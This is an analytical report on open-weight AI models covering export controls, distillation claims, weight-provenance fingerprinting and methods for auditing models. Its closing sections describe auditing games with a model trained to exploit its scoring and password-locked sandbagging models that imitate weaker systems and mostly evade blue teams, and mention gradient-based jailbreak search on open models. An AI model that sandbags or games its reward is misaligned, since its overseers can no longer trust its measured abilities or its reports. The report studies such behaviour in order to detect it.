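An adapted model inherits what its base model learned, along with its tokeniser. The local laboratory usually doesn't know what text the original developer trained on, so it can't easily tell what the model has absorbed about, say, a disputed border. The tokeniser can also be a poor fit for the local language. If it splits a Burmese sentence into three times as many pieces as the same sentence in English, the Burmese version takes about three times as much computation to process. The laboratory can change the tokeniser, but it then has to train the model to use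 the new pieces.

A country also needs chips to run its models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new American licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are excluded, subject to reporting, but AI Singapore isn't one. It may therefore build Sea-Lion from Chinese weights and still need the American government's permission to get the chips.

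Open weights protect a country from losing access to models it already has. A foreign supplier can cut off access to a closed model, and governments can order it to do so. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Neither a foreign supplier nor its government can cut off access to a copy of Qwen already on a server in Singapore.

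But the copy doesn't improve. Lambert and Brand report that the best Chinese open model's score on one broad index quadrupled in 18 months. A country that lost access to new releases at the start of that period would have ended it with a model that scored a quarter as high as the best Chinese open model. Fine-tuning the old model might be enough for translation or filling in forms, but relying on it would soon be a serious handicap in writing software or defending a network against a modern attack.

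In their Stanford brief, Meinhardt and colleagues expected wide adoption of Chinese models to change how countries rely on one another. A country that adopts an open-weight model relies on the developer for its next model, but hardly at all for the one it already has.

### What Washington did after Kimi K3

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 prompted talk of banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry's open letter then defended open weights, and Amodei said he didn't support a ban. But there are reasonable arguments for one. American companies that build on Chinese models help make them the standard that programmers worldwide design for. The models might also contain weaknesses or hidden behaviour that nobody has found. And a company that depends on a Chinese developer's next release could lose access to it in a political dispute.

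A ban would do little about the first of these worries, because developers in other countries would go on using the same models. American companies would have to pay more for closed models or accept weaker open ones, and American hosts would lose business. When a host sells access to a Chinese model with a permissive licence, the host keeps the revenue and the Chinese developer may get nothing. K3's stricter licence changes this for large hosts, but a ban on all Chinese weights would also cover models whose developers earn nothing from American use.

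The broadest measure that followed came in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries. The rule doesn't stop an American company from downloading Chinese weights, running them or building a product on them.

The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. The removal came a month after China proposed a control on weights with the same computing threshold.

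Another possible response is to publish more American models. Shivam describes the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia announced in March 2026 to develop open models with companies including Mistral from France and Sarvam from India. New American releases can find users quickly, as OpenAI's GPT-OSS did. More American models would give countries like Singapore another supplier, whereas a ban would only reduce American companies' choices.

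### The distillation dispute

American developers also claim that Chinese companies have been distilling their closed models without permission. The accused companies publish the weights of many of their models, so if the claims are true, some of the ability that American companies paid to develop ends up in files that anyone can download.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (Reuters, in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

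Moonshot had already denied in July that K3's performance came from distillation, telling a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. K3's architecture is public, so outsiders can confirm that it differs from earlier designs. But that doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can change the architecture and also train on another model's answers.

The figure of 200 million exchanges also doesn't measure how much any model gained. If each produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 200 billion, about 1.4% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to build a large model's general knowledge. It could still matter a great deal in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular kinds of task, because good worked examples are scarce and expensive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told VOA (2026)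 that he expects efforts to block distillation to slow some developers' intermediate releases soon, and limits on computing to have more effect on the big training runs behind new flagship models.

The strongest sign that distillation helped is a delay at Z.ai. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources. If that is right, Z.ai had been relying on answers from American models. But this is one person's account, Z.ai didn't respond, and the companies alleging distillation compete with those they accuse.

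### The rule on overseas computing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, and BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop these rentals. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country on an American list that includes Russia and Iran. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't stay below the limit by spreading its work among them. The rule can also apply to chips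 a data centre already owns, if it starts using them for such a customer.

The unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

That is enough to train a small model but awkward for a large one. At sixteen bits, the limit allows 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at peak. A large training run might achieve 40% of this, or 3 × 10¹⁷. If Moonshot trained K3 with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, as estimated earlier, repeating the run within the limit would take:

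9 × 10²⁴ / (3 × 10¹⁷) = 3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 347 days

Eight-bit arithmetic could cut this to about six months. Either way, the developer would also need computing power for experiments and reinforcement learning, and rivals would release several models in the meantime.

Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and claims that a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times larger.

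These delays are forecasts by unnamed people, and the worst ones assume a complete cutoff, but the rule could allow some access. VOA reports that BIS will review licence requests case by case, and that some data centres already providing this kind of service have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

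The rule's legal basis is uncertain as well. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing power over the internet wasn't an export, since the customer never receives a chip, and that it supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access. BIS apparently believed it needed such a law. A company challenging the rule in court could cite BIS's earlier advice.

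Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Alibaba and Moonshot depend on overseas data centres more than their rivals do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could later leave China less vulnerable to American restrictions.

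The rule would reduce the supply of new weights to countries that build on Chinese weights, though it would not affect those already published. Washington may consider this acceptable if it slows Chinese developers, but some of those countries will notice that the rule also harms them.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has also been deciding how tightly to restrict exports of Chinese models. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) invited comments until 15 November. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. The draft would prohibit the export of six of these, including certain tools for generating malicious code, and require a licence for the other 17.

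The licence requirement covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, important checkpoints, source code and training methods. A model falls under it if it crosses any one of three thresholds, which ChinaTalk (2026) examined in detail:

| Threshold | Chinese models that cross it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None released by 20 October 2026; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
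| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| "Global leading capability", meaning a place in the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking |

The parameter threshold covers models that the computing threshold does not. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is nearly eleven times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3. But a developer could avoid the parameter threshold by making its next model slightly smaller.

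The capability threshold is the hardest to predict. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and global use, but it doesn't name a ranking, and rankings often differ. ChinaTalk points out that a fairly weak model could qualify just by being popular. A developer might not know whether its model needs a licence until other people have tested it.

The draft would restrict open release only lightly. It excludes technology that is already public, so it doesn't affect downloaded copies of K3 or older Qwen models. New open-weight releases above a threshold would need an automatic licence, which MOFCOM said in published answers to reporters would be approved more or less immediately once a developer filed. The controls would not cover selling access through an app or online service, but they would cover installing a restricted model on someone else's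 computers abroad, which matters to foreign hosts that work directly with a Chinese developer.

Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. Colville thought compliance could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. An automatic licence also gives the ministry a record of every important release and an established procedure it could make less automatic during a dispute.

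These controls were still a draft on 20 November, when the American law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), described their scope as unsettled. But one part took effect on 16 October and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says that licensing model weights for use abroad requires registration, and warns companies not to rely on the planned exemptions yet. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

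Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The draft rules may explain Alibaba's decision, but Alibaba may also have wanted to protect its hosting business, as its licence for the largest Qwen 3.8 model already did. ChinaTalk notes that the draft could temporarily encourage open releases, since the rules won't cover anything published before they are final.

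### Wider capability or wider influence?

Advocates of more open weights usually say that open models spread capability to countries that couldn't otherwise afford it. Sea-Lion is a good example, and the $37,000 calculation shows why this is possible. Critics answer that the releasing country gains influence, because others design their software around its models and adopt whatever its developers built into them.

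Some of this influence is real, but the evidence suggests it is fragile. Llama lost its place among hosted open models in about seven months, and the United States couldn't use its earlier lead to prevent that. AI Singapore has used base models from two American companies and a Chinese one. Users stay longer with a model they have fine-tuned. Llama still had 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, long after it had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten, though most new work had moved to other models.

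Influence over content could last longer. A base model may present history or politics as its home government prefers, and a model derived from it can keep some of that slant without its developers noticing. Government evaluators have tested Chinese models for this kind of slant. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to reduce it once they find it.

The releasing state has the most power over models that don't exist yet. MOFCOM hinted at how it might use this power when it promised to make technology exports easier between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted, if they share technology or cooperate on building capability. A country that wants early access to the next large Qwen or Kimi model, or its developer's help in running it, might have a reason to join. This is ordinary diplomatic leverage, and it is stronger if the country has no other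 supplier.

The draft controls also suggest that Beijing sees open release as both a risk and a way to gain influence. A published model helps rivals as well as friends, and the government can't take it back. If downloads only made other countries more dependent on China, the government would have little reason to require a licence for the most capable models. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Bloomberg that China is trying to balance international business against strategic control, and increasingly treats its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets.

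The number of suppliers matters more than the nationality of the current leader. If American, European and Chinese developers all publish models of similar quality, a country can adapt whichever suits it and switch when the terms get worse. If only one country's developers do, its government can ask for something in return. Alibaba's unpublished flagship model is an early test of this, because many derivatives are built on Qwen. The developers of those derivatives can stay with the older Qwen weights, move to another Chinese developer's models or switch to a model such as GPT-OSS or Nemotron. It will probably take months of new derivatives to show which they prefer.

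## What do the released files reveal about a model's origin?

Outsiders can often tell when a developer has built on someone else's weights, even if the developer doesn't say so, because the released files describe the network's design in detail and fine-tuning leaves most of the original weights nearly unchanged. It is much harder to tell what data a model was trained on, or whether it learned from another model's answers.

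### Reading the files without running the model

Weight files usually include an index that lists every block of numbers, with its name, dimensions and number format. Anyone can read the index without loading the model, and work out the model's size from it.

Solar Open, from the South Korean startup Upstage, shows how this works. According to Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the model has 48 layers with 129 experts each, represents each token with 4,096 numbers and has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. Nearly all of its parameters are in three places:

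- experts: 48 × 129 × 3 × 4,096 × 1,280 = 97.4 billion
- attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens: 48 × (2 × 4,096 × 8,192 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024) = 3.6 billion
- tables that turn tokens into numbers and back: 2 × 196,608 × 4,096 = 1.6 billion

These add up to 102.6 billion, the total that Upstage reports. The number format is less informative, because it shows how the developer stored the weights but not necessarily how they were trained.

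The tokeniser gives some clues about its makers' priorities. Upstage built the Solar Open tokeniser with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Korean made up 22% of the sample, so the vocabulary contains many Korean word fragments. In a test on Korean answers, each token covered 4.69 bytes of text on average, compared with 3.45 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. But the sample used to build a tokeniser can differ from the text used to train the model. Developers also reuse each other's tokenisers, so two models with the same tokeniser are only weak evidence of shared weights.

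### Rakuten AI 3.0

The Japanese company Rakuten announced Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. On the model card, Rakuten (2026) lists 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and credits "the best from the open-source community" but doesn't name a base model. According to its press release, Rakuten developed the model as part of GENIAC, a project promoted by Japan's economy ministry.

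Users who opened the configuration file for Rakuten's model found the value "deepseek_v3", according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. DeepSeek V3 has the same total and active parameter counts as Rakuten's model. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported in March 2026 that Rakuten had not responded.

The configuration value identifies only the network's design, so it would be the same if Rakuten had trained new weights for that design. Cost doesn't rule this out, since renting the chips to repeat DeepSeek's main training run would cost about $6 million at the rates used earlier. Still, the matching size and Rakuten's acknowledgment of the open-source community suggest that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. Comparing the two sets of weights would be a much stronger test.

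A developer can rename the configuration value in seconds, so the value may reveal a careless copy, but a different name doesn't prove that the model is original. The files also can't show which model a company runs on its own servers. KOCPC reported suspicions that Rakuten's website used a different model, because the site accepted images and DeepSeek V3 does not.

### How cosine similarity misleads

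The simplest way to compare weights is to treat them as two long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 if both lists are long, unrelated and centred on zero. A score near 1 can therefore be evidence of copying, but not if both lists are centred on some other number, because unrelated lists can then also score near 1.

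The lists a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, even though knowing whether an entry in a is high or low doesn't help predict the same entry in b. Σaᵢbᵢ is 4.00 and each list's sum of squares is 4.04, so the similarity is 4.00/4.04. Two long lists whose entries vary independently around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 also have a similarity of about 0.99, because 1/(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99.

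Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's average before calculating the cosine. The two lists become (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), and their correlation is exactly 0.

Some weights in a language model do behave like this. Normalisation layers bring activations to a steady scale, then multiply each dimension by its own weight. These weights usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive.

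### The dispute over Solar Open

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). He had found that some of the two models' normalisation weights were 96.8% similar, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project that required them to train models from scratch, and one team was about to be eliminated.

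Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public briefing the next day. Digital Today reported that he showed training logs and checkpoints and said the disputed weights were only about 0.0004% of the model. The published dimensions support this figure, since 2 × 48 × 4,096 is about 393,000 weights out of 102.6 billion. Kim also argued that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different from other models, but a comparison of normalisation weights can't show that.

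Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing his analysis before cross-checking it. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* then compared the normalisation weights again, this time with two controls. The controls were INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi, which Microsoft developed independently.

| Models compared | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
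|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |

(The figures for Phi come from the most similar layer, where Solar Open and GLM also reach a cosine of 0.99.)

Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a correlation within about 1/√4,096 = 0.016 of zero, so 0.01 is no more than chance would produce. Solar Open's layers were also only slightly more similar to the GLM layers in the same position (average cosine similarity 0.950) than to the others (0.940). INTELLECT-3, by contrast, kept a correlation of almost exactly 1 even though fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of these weights in its first three layers.

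This removes Ko's evidence, but it doesn't prove that Upstage trained its model from scratch. A developer could copy the rest of a model and reset its normalisation weights, and Sionic AI itself says these weights are too few to decide the question. The logs and checkpoints are better evidence. The amount of computing required also makes Upstage's account plausible. Training 12 billion active parameters on 19.7 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The 480 B200 chips Upstage reports using could do that in about 38 days at 40% of peak speed, well within the company's three-month schedule.

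Kim also said that Solar Open's tokeniser shares about 80,000 of its 196,000 tokens, or 41%, with GLM's, while tokenisers of the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. GLM's tokeniser has only about 150,000 tokens, so the shared tokens make up 53% of it, which is still below Kim's threshold. However, a low overlap does not rule out reused weights, because a developer can replace a tokeniser and keep most of the weights.

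Ko later argued that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without credit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Upstage replied that this code isn't public. In its technical report, Upstage disclosed that it kept Solar Open's arrangement of experts close to those of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5. It did correct one credit, for open-source code in the software that runs Solar Open.

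A model can also inherit only some of its weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses that about 2.3% of the model's 250 billion parameters, or nearly six billion, started from the weights of its predecessor, Solar Open. The question of whether a model was trained from scratch may therefore not have a yes-or-no answer.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei had faced a similar accusation in July 2025, when an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that the company had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns across layers. Huawei denied that it had continued training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences.

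HonestAGI's measure was already a correlation, so it did not have the problem found in the Solar Open analysis. But it reduces the millions of weights in each layer to a single number, their spread. If the spread tends to grow with depth in both models, the correlation will be high even if the models share no weights.

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested a fingerprint of this kind, called PDF, which compares models by correlating the standard deviations of their successive layers. It gave high scores to models with a shared base, but its scores for independently trained models overlapped substantially with those for different sizes of model from the same series. Chen and colleagues' own fingerprint, which uses the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer, separates those two groups better and can match models of different sizes from the same series.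 A layer-by-layer summary can therefore reflect a common design and training method as well as copied weights, so HonestAGI's correlation doesn't by itself show that Huawei copied Qwen.

### Testing against chance

A similarity score is more useful if the tester can calculate how often unrelated models would score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate this exactly, using the order of a network's hidden units.

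The order of the units doesn't affect a model's output, so every order is equally likely if training starts from random weights. Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in another, then check whether the paired units have the same positions. The pairing looks like a random shuffle if the models were trained independently, but if one is a fine-tune of the other, unit 7 in one usually matches unit 7 in the other. The test then calculates a p-value, the probability that the positions would agree at least this closely if the models were independent.

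Researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with Llama 2's architecture to see which were related. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. The test detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2.

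Someone searching for an unknown ancestor needs extremely small p-values, because comparing one model with two million others at a threshold of 0.001 would produce about 2,000 false matches.

A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first lines the units up by their activations. It gave results close to zero for every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch. For 141 pairs of independent models, its results looked like chance. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Unlike the first test, it does not give exact p-values.

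Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Their method, MDIR, calculates the rotation that best maps one model's table onto the other's, using only the tokens they share. Rotating the whole network in a consistent way doesn't change its output, so training has little reason to do it, and a derivative mostly keeps its ancestor's orientation. Let d be the number of dimensions, and let t measure how closely the rotation resembles a simple reordering of them, with t = d for a perfect match. Then:

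p = d! × exp(−t²/2)

The factor d! allows for every possible reordering. With d = 4,096, p falls below 0.001 once t exceeds about 245, which is 6% of a perfect match. This helps explain why Zhang and Goldstein still got strong results on models trained for trillions of additional tokens.

On LeaFBench, a set of related and unrelated models, MDIR classified every pair correctly. Zhang and Goldstein also compared how many related pairs each method detected while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of unrelated pairs. MDIR detected all of them, PDF 99.2%, HuRef 94.3%, REEF 63.4% and a gradient-based method 37.4%. MDIR is their own method, and the benchmark contains few attempts to disguise a model's origin. They acknowledge that some combinations of changes to the weights might escape detection.

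An accuser can also cheat. *SELF* (2025) warns that some fingerprints, including HuRef, depend on inputs the tester chooses. An accuser could search for inputs that make two unrelated models look alike. Tests that use only the weights avoid this problem.

### Why distillation escapes these tests

Distillation doesn't copy weights, so Zhu and colleagues' method correctly classifies a distilled model that started from random weights as independent of the original. Comparing weights therefore can't settle the American companies' accusations of distillation against Chinese developers, even if Anthropic and OpenAI let an auditor use their weights.

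A weight comparison can also mislead by revealing only part of a model's origin. *TokenPrint* (2026) examined a model built on Llama and distilled from DeepSeek V3. Comparing weights would identify Llama as its ancestor but miss DeepSeek. The distilled model's choice of first token agreed with DeepSeek's more often than a comparable Llama-based model's did, by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This kind of agreement is suggestive, but it could have other causes. In the same test, models that shared one laboratory's data also clustered together. Two developers might train on the same public collection of answers, or on web pages full of text from the same chatbot.

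### What the weights reveal about training data

Researchers use membership tests to find out whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. They run the text through the model and measure the loss, which is usually lower on text the model trained on. But the loss is also low on predictable text, so the tester needs to compare the result with similar texts that the developer definitely didn't use. Articles published after training meet that requirement, but they contain new names and events, which could also explain a higher loss.

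Testing a whole collection gives stronger evidence than testing one document. Suppose a test flags 30% of the documents a model trained on and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a newspaper ran it on 10,000 of its articles, the test would flag about 100 if the developer had used none of them and about 3,000 if the developer had used them all. Although one flagged article would prove little, 3,000 flags would be strong evidence that the developer trained on the newspaper's archive.

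Another approach uses the order of examples in a published dataset to test whether a model was trained on it. If the order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should not, on average, assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 999 random shuffles, the p-value is 1/1,000. The test is useful for checking whether a developer trained on benchmark questions, but it fails if the developer shuffled them first.

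A negative result is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a document, since a document that appeared once among trillions of tokens may leave no measurable trace. A positive result doesn't show how the text reached the model, which may have learned it from a quotation or inherited it from a base model. Zhang and Goldstein mention a case in which people linked the model Llama3-V to another, MiniCPM, by testing it on rare ancient Chinese inscriptions. Shared knowledge this unusual points to a common source, but that source could be copied data or copied weights.

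### Why the files can't reproduce a training run

Even a complete list of the training documents wouldn't be enough to repeat a training run without the filtering and training code, which developers usually withhold. Upstage's report says that 4.5 trillion of Solar Open's training tokens were synthetic and that the mixture changed between phases. Nobody could work out these facts from the weights, because many different training runs can produce similar models. Small rounding differences between chips can also make two runs of the same recipe end with different weights.

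Newsspace (2026) reports that, for a model to count as trained from scratch, South Korea's science ministry required randomly initialised weights and verification of the entire training log and checkpoints, not just the released files. Checkpoints are harder to fake than a log because an auditor who also has the data and code can restart training from one checkpoint, run it briefly and see whether the result comes close to the next.

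## What can outsiders learn by running and probing a model they hold?

Outsiders can often tell from the weight files which model a developer started from, but they have to run a model to find out how it behaves. With the weights, they can test it under conditions they control and train it further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. They can also examine its activations, but in a 2026 comparison on 56 models, this helped less than well-chosen prompts did.

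### What the weights add

In early 2024, outside auditors usually had only black-box access to the leading closed models. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was too little. Testers can prove a failure exists by finding an example, but they can't prove there are no others, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try.

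Casper and colleagues also described "outside-the-box" access, which covers things like training data, code and the developer's own test results. Most open-weight releases include little of this.

| What a tester might do | Ordinary paid service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Yes | Yes |
| See the probability of every possible next token | Sometimes, for a few tokens | Yes |
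| Remove the provider's input and output filters | Rarely | Yes |
| Train the model further | Sometimes, within limits | Yes |
| Read or change activations | No | Yes |
| Check the training data | No | Only if the developer publishes it |

Tests on a downloaded model are private, and the developer can't change the model between tests. If testers use the developer's own service instead, the developer can see their questions and might train the next version to answer them.

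Exact probabilities help outsiders measure how likely a model is to give a rare answer. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a question with a particular dangerous sentence. A customer would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Someone with the weights can calculate the chance in one run by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, but only if they already know which sentence to check.

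The weights also let a tester calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output. An attacker can use this to search for prompts that produce harmful answers. Open weights can help outsiders find flaws in closed models too. Casper and colleagues note that people found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

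*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box tests, partly because they work on any model and show how the system would behave in practice. A pattern in the activations is harder to interpret because someone still has to work out whether it affects what users see.

### Linear probes

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether the model's answer is honest.

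Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a researcher records them for two honest answers and two deceptive ones:

| Answer | Activations | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 4) | −7 |
| Honest | (2, 2) | −1 |
| Deceptive | (3, 2) | 1 |
| Deceptive | (4, 0) | 7 |

The honest answers average (1.5, 3) and the deceptive ones (3.5, 1). Subtracting the first average from the second gives the direction (2, −2), which the probe uses to score any answer with activations (a₁, a₂):

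score = 2a₁ − 2a₂ − 1

Subtracting 1 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. A new answer with activations (3, 1) scores 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so the probe classifies it as deceptive. Researchers often choose the multipliers with a statistical method such as logistic regression instead, but use the finished probe the same way.

A probe can pick up anything that happened to accompany deception in its training examples. If writing in double negatives adds 2 to the first activation, the honest answer at (2, 2) moves to (4, 2). Its score rises from −1 to 3, so the probe wrongly flags it as deceptive.

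A probe can also succeed by chance. With 4,096 activations per answer and only 100 answers, some probe will almost always separate the answers perfectly, even if the researcher labels them at random. Researchers therefore have to check a probe on answers they didn't use to build it.

Casper and colleagues describe how a probe's failure could help an auditor check whether a model panders to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only accumulate examples in which the model didn't pander. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two differently. It still isn't proof, since a more complicated classifier might succeed where a linear probe failed.

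### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to decide what to look for before building a probe. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a small network that looks for recurring patterns in activations without any labels. It converts a list of activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to reduce

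|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises poor rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose h is (3, 4) and three features are available, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild h with strengths 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third can rebuild h alone with a strength of 5, so training favours the third. In a real model, that feature might correspond to a recognisable idea, such as government regulation.

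To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This is partly guesswork. The autoencoder also reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, so a behaviour may depend on something it leaves out.

### Steering

Steering changes activations while the model runs. The researcher chooses a direction v and a strength α, and replaces h with

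h′ = h + αv

In the probe example, the direction from deceptive to honest is (−2, 2). Adding it once to the deceptive activations (4, 0) gives (2, 2), which the probe scores as honest. The later layers then run on the changed activations, and the researcher compares the new answer with the original.

If steering the model along a direction changes its answer in the expected way, the direction probably affects what the model writes, whereas a probe shows only that the two are correlated. But steering alters the model, so the answer may reflect behavior that the unmodified model would never show.

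### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can test how well these methods work by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In a 2025 auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three teams found the objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much each tool or kind of access contributed.

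*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much harder game, which tested whether a team could spot "sandbagging", when a model performs worse than it can. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners produced five models. The sandbagging models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

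A blue team of three or four people then had to pick out the sandbaggers. In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them.

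The sandbaggers were hard to catch from their answers because the red team had trained them to imitate a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked normal for a less able system.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Fine-tuning a sandbagger on one correct answer to an evaluation question restored its full performance. One example can't teach a model a whole subject, so a large improvement suggests the ability was already there. This test exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing.

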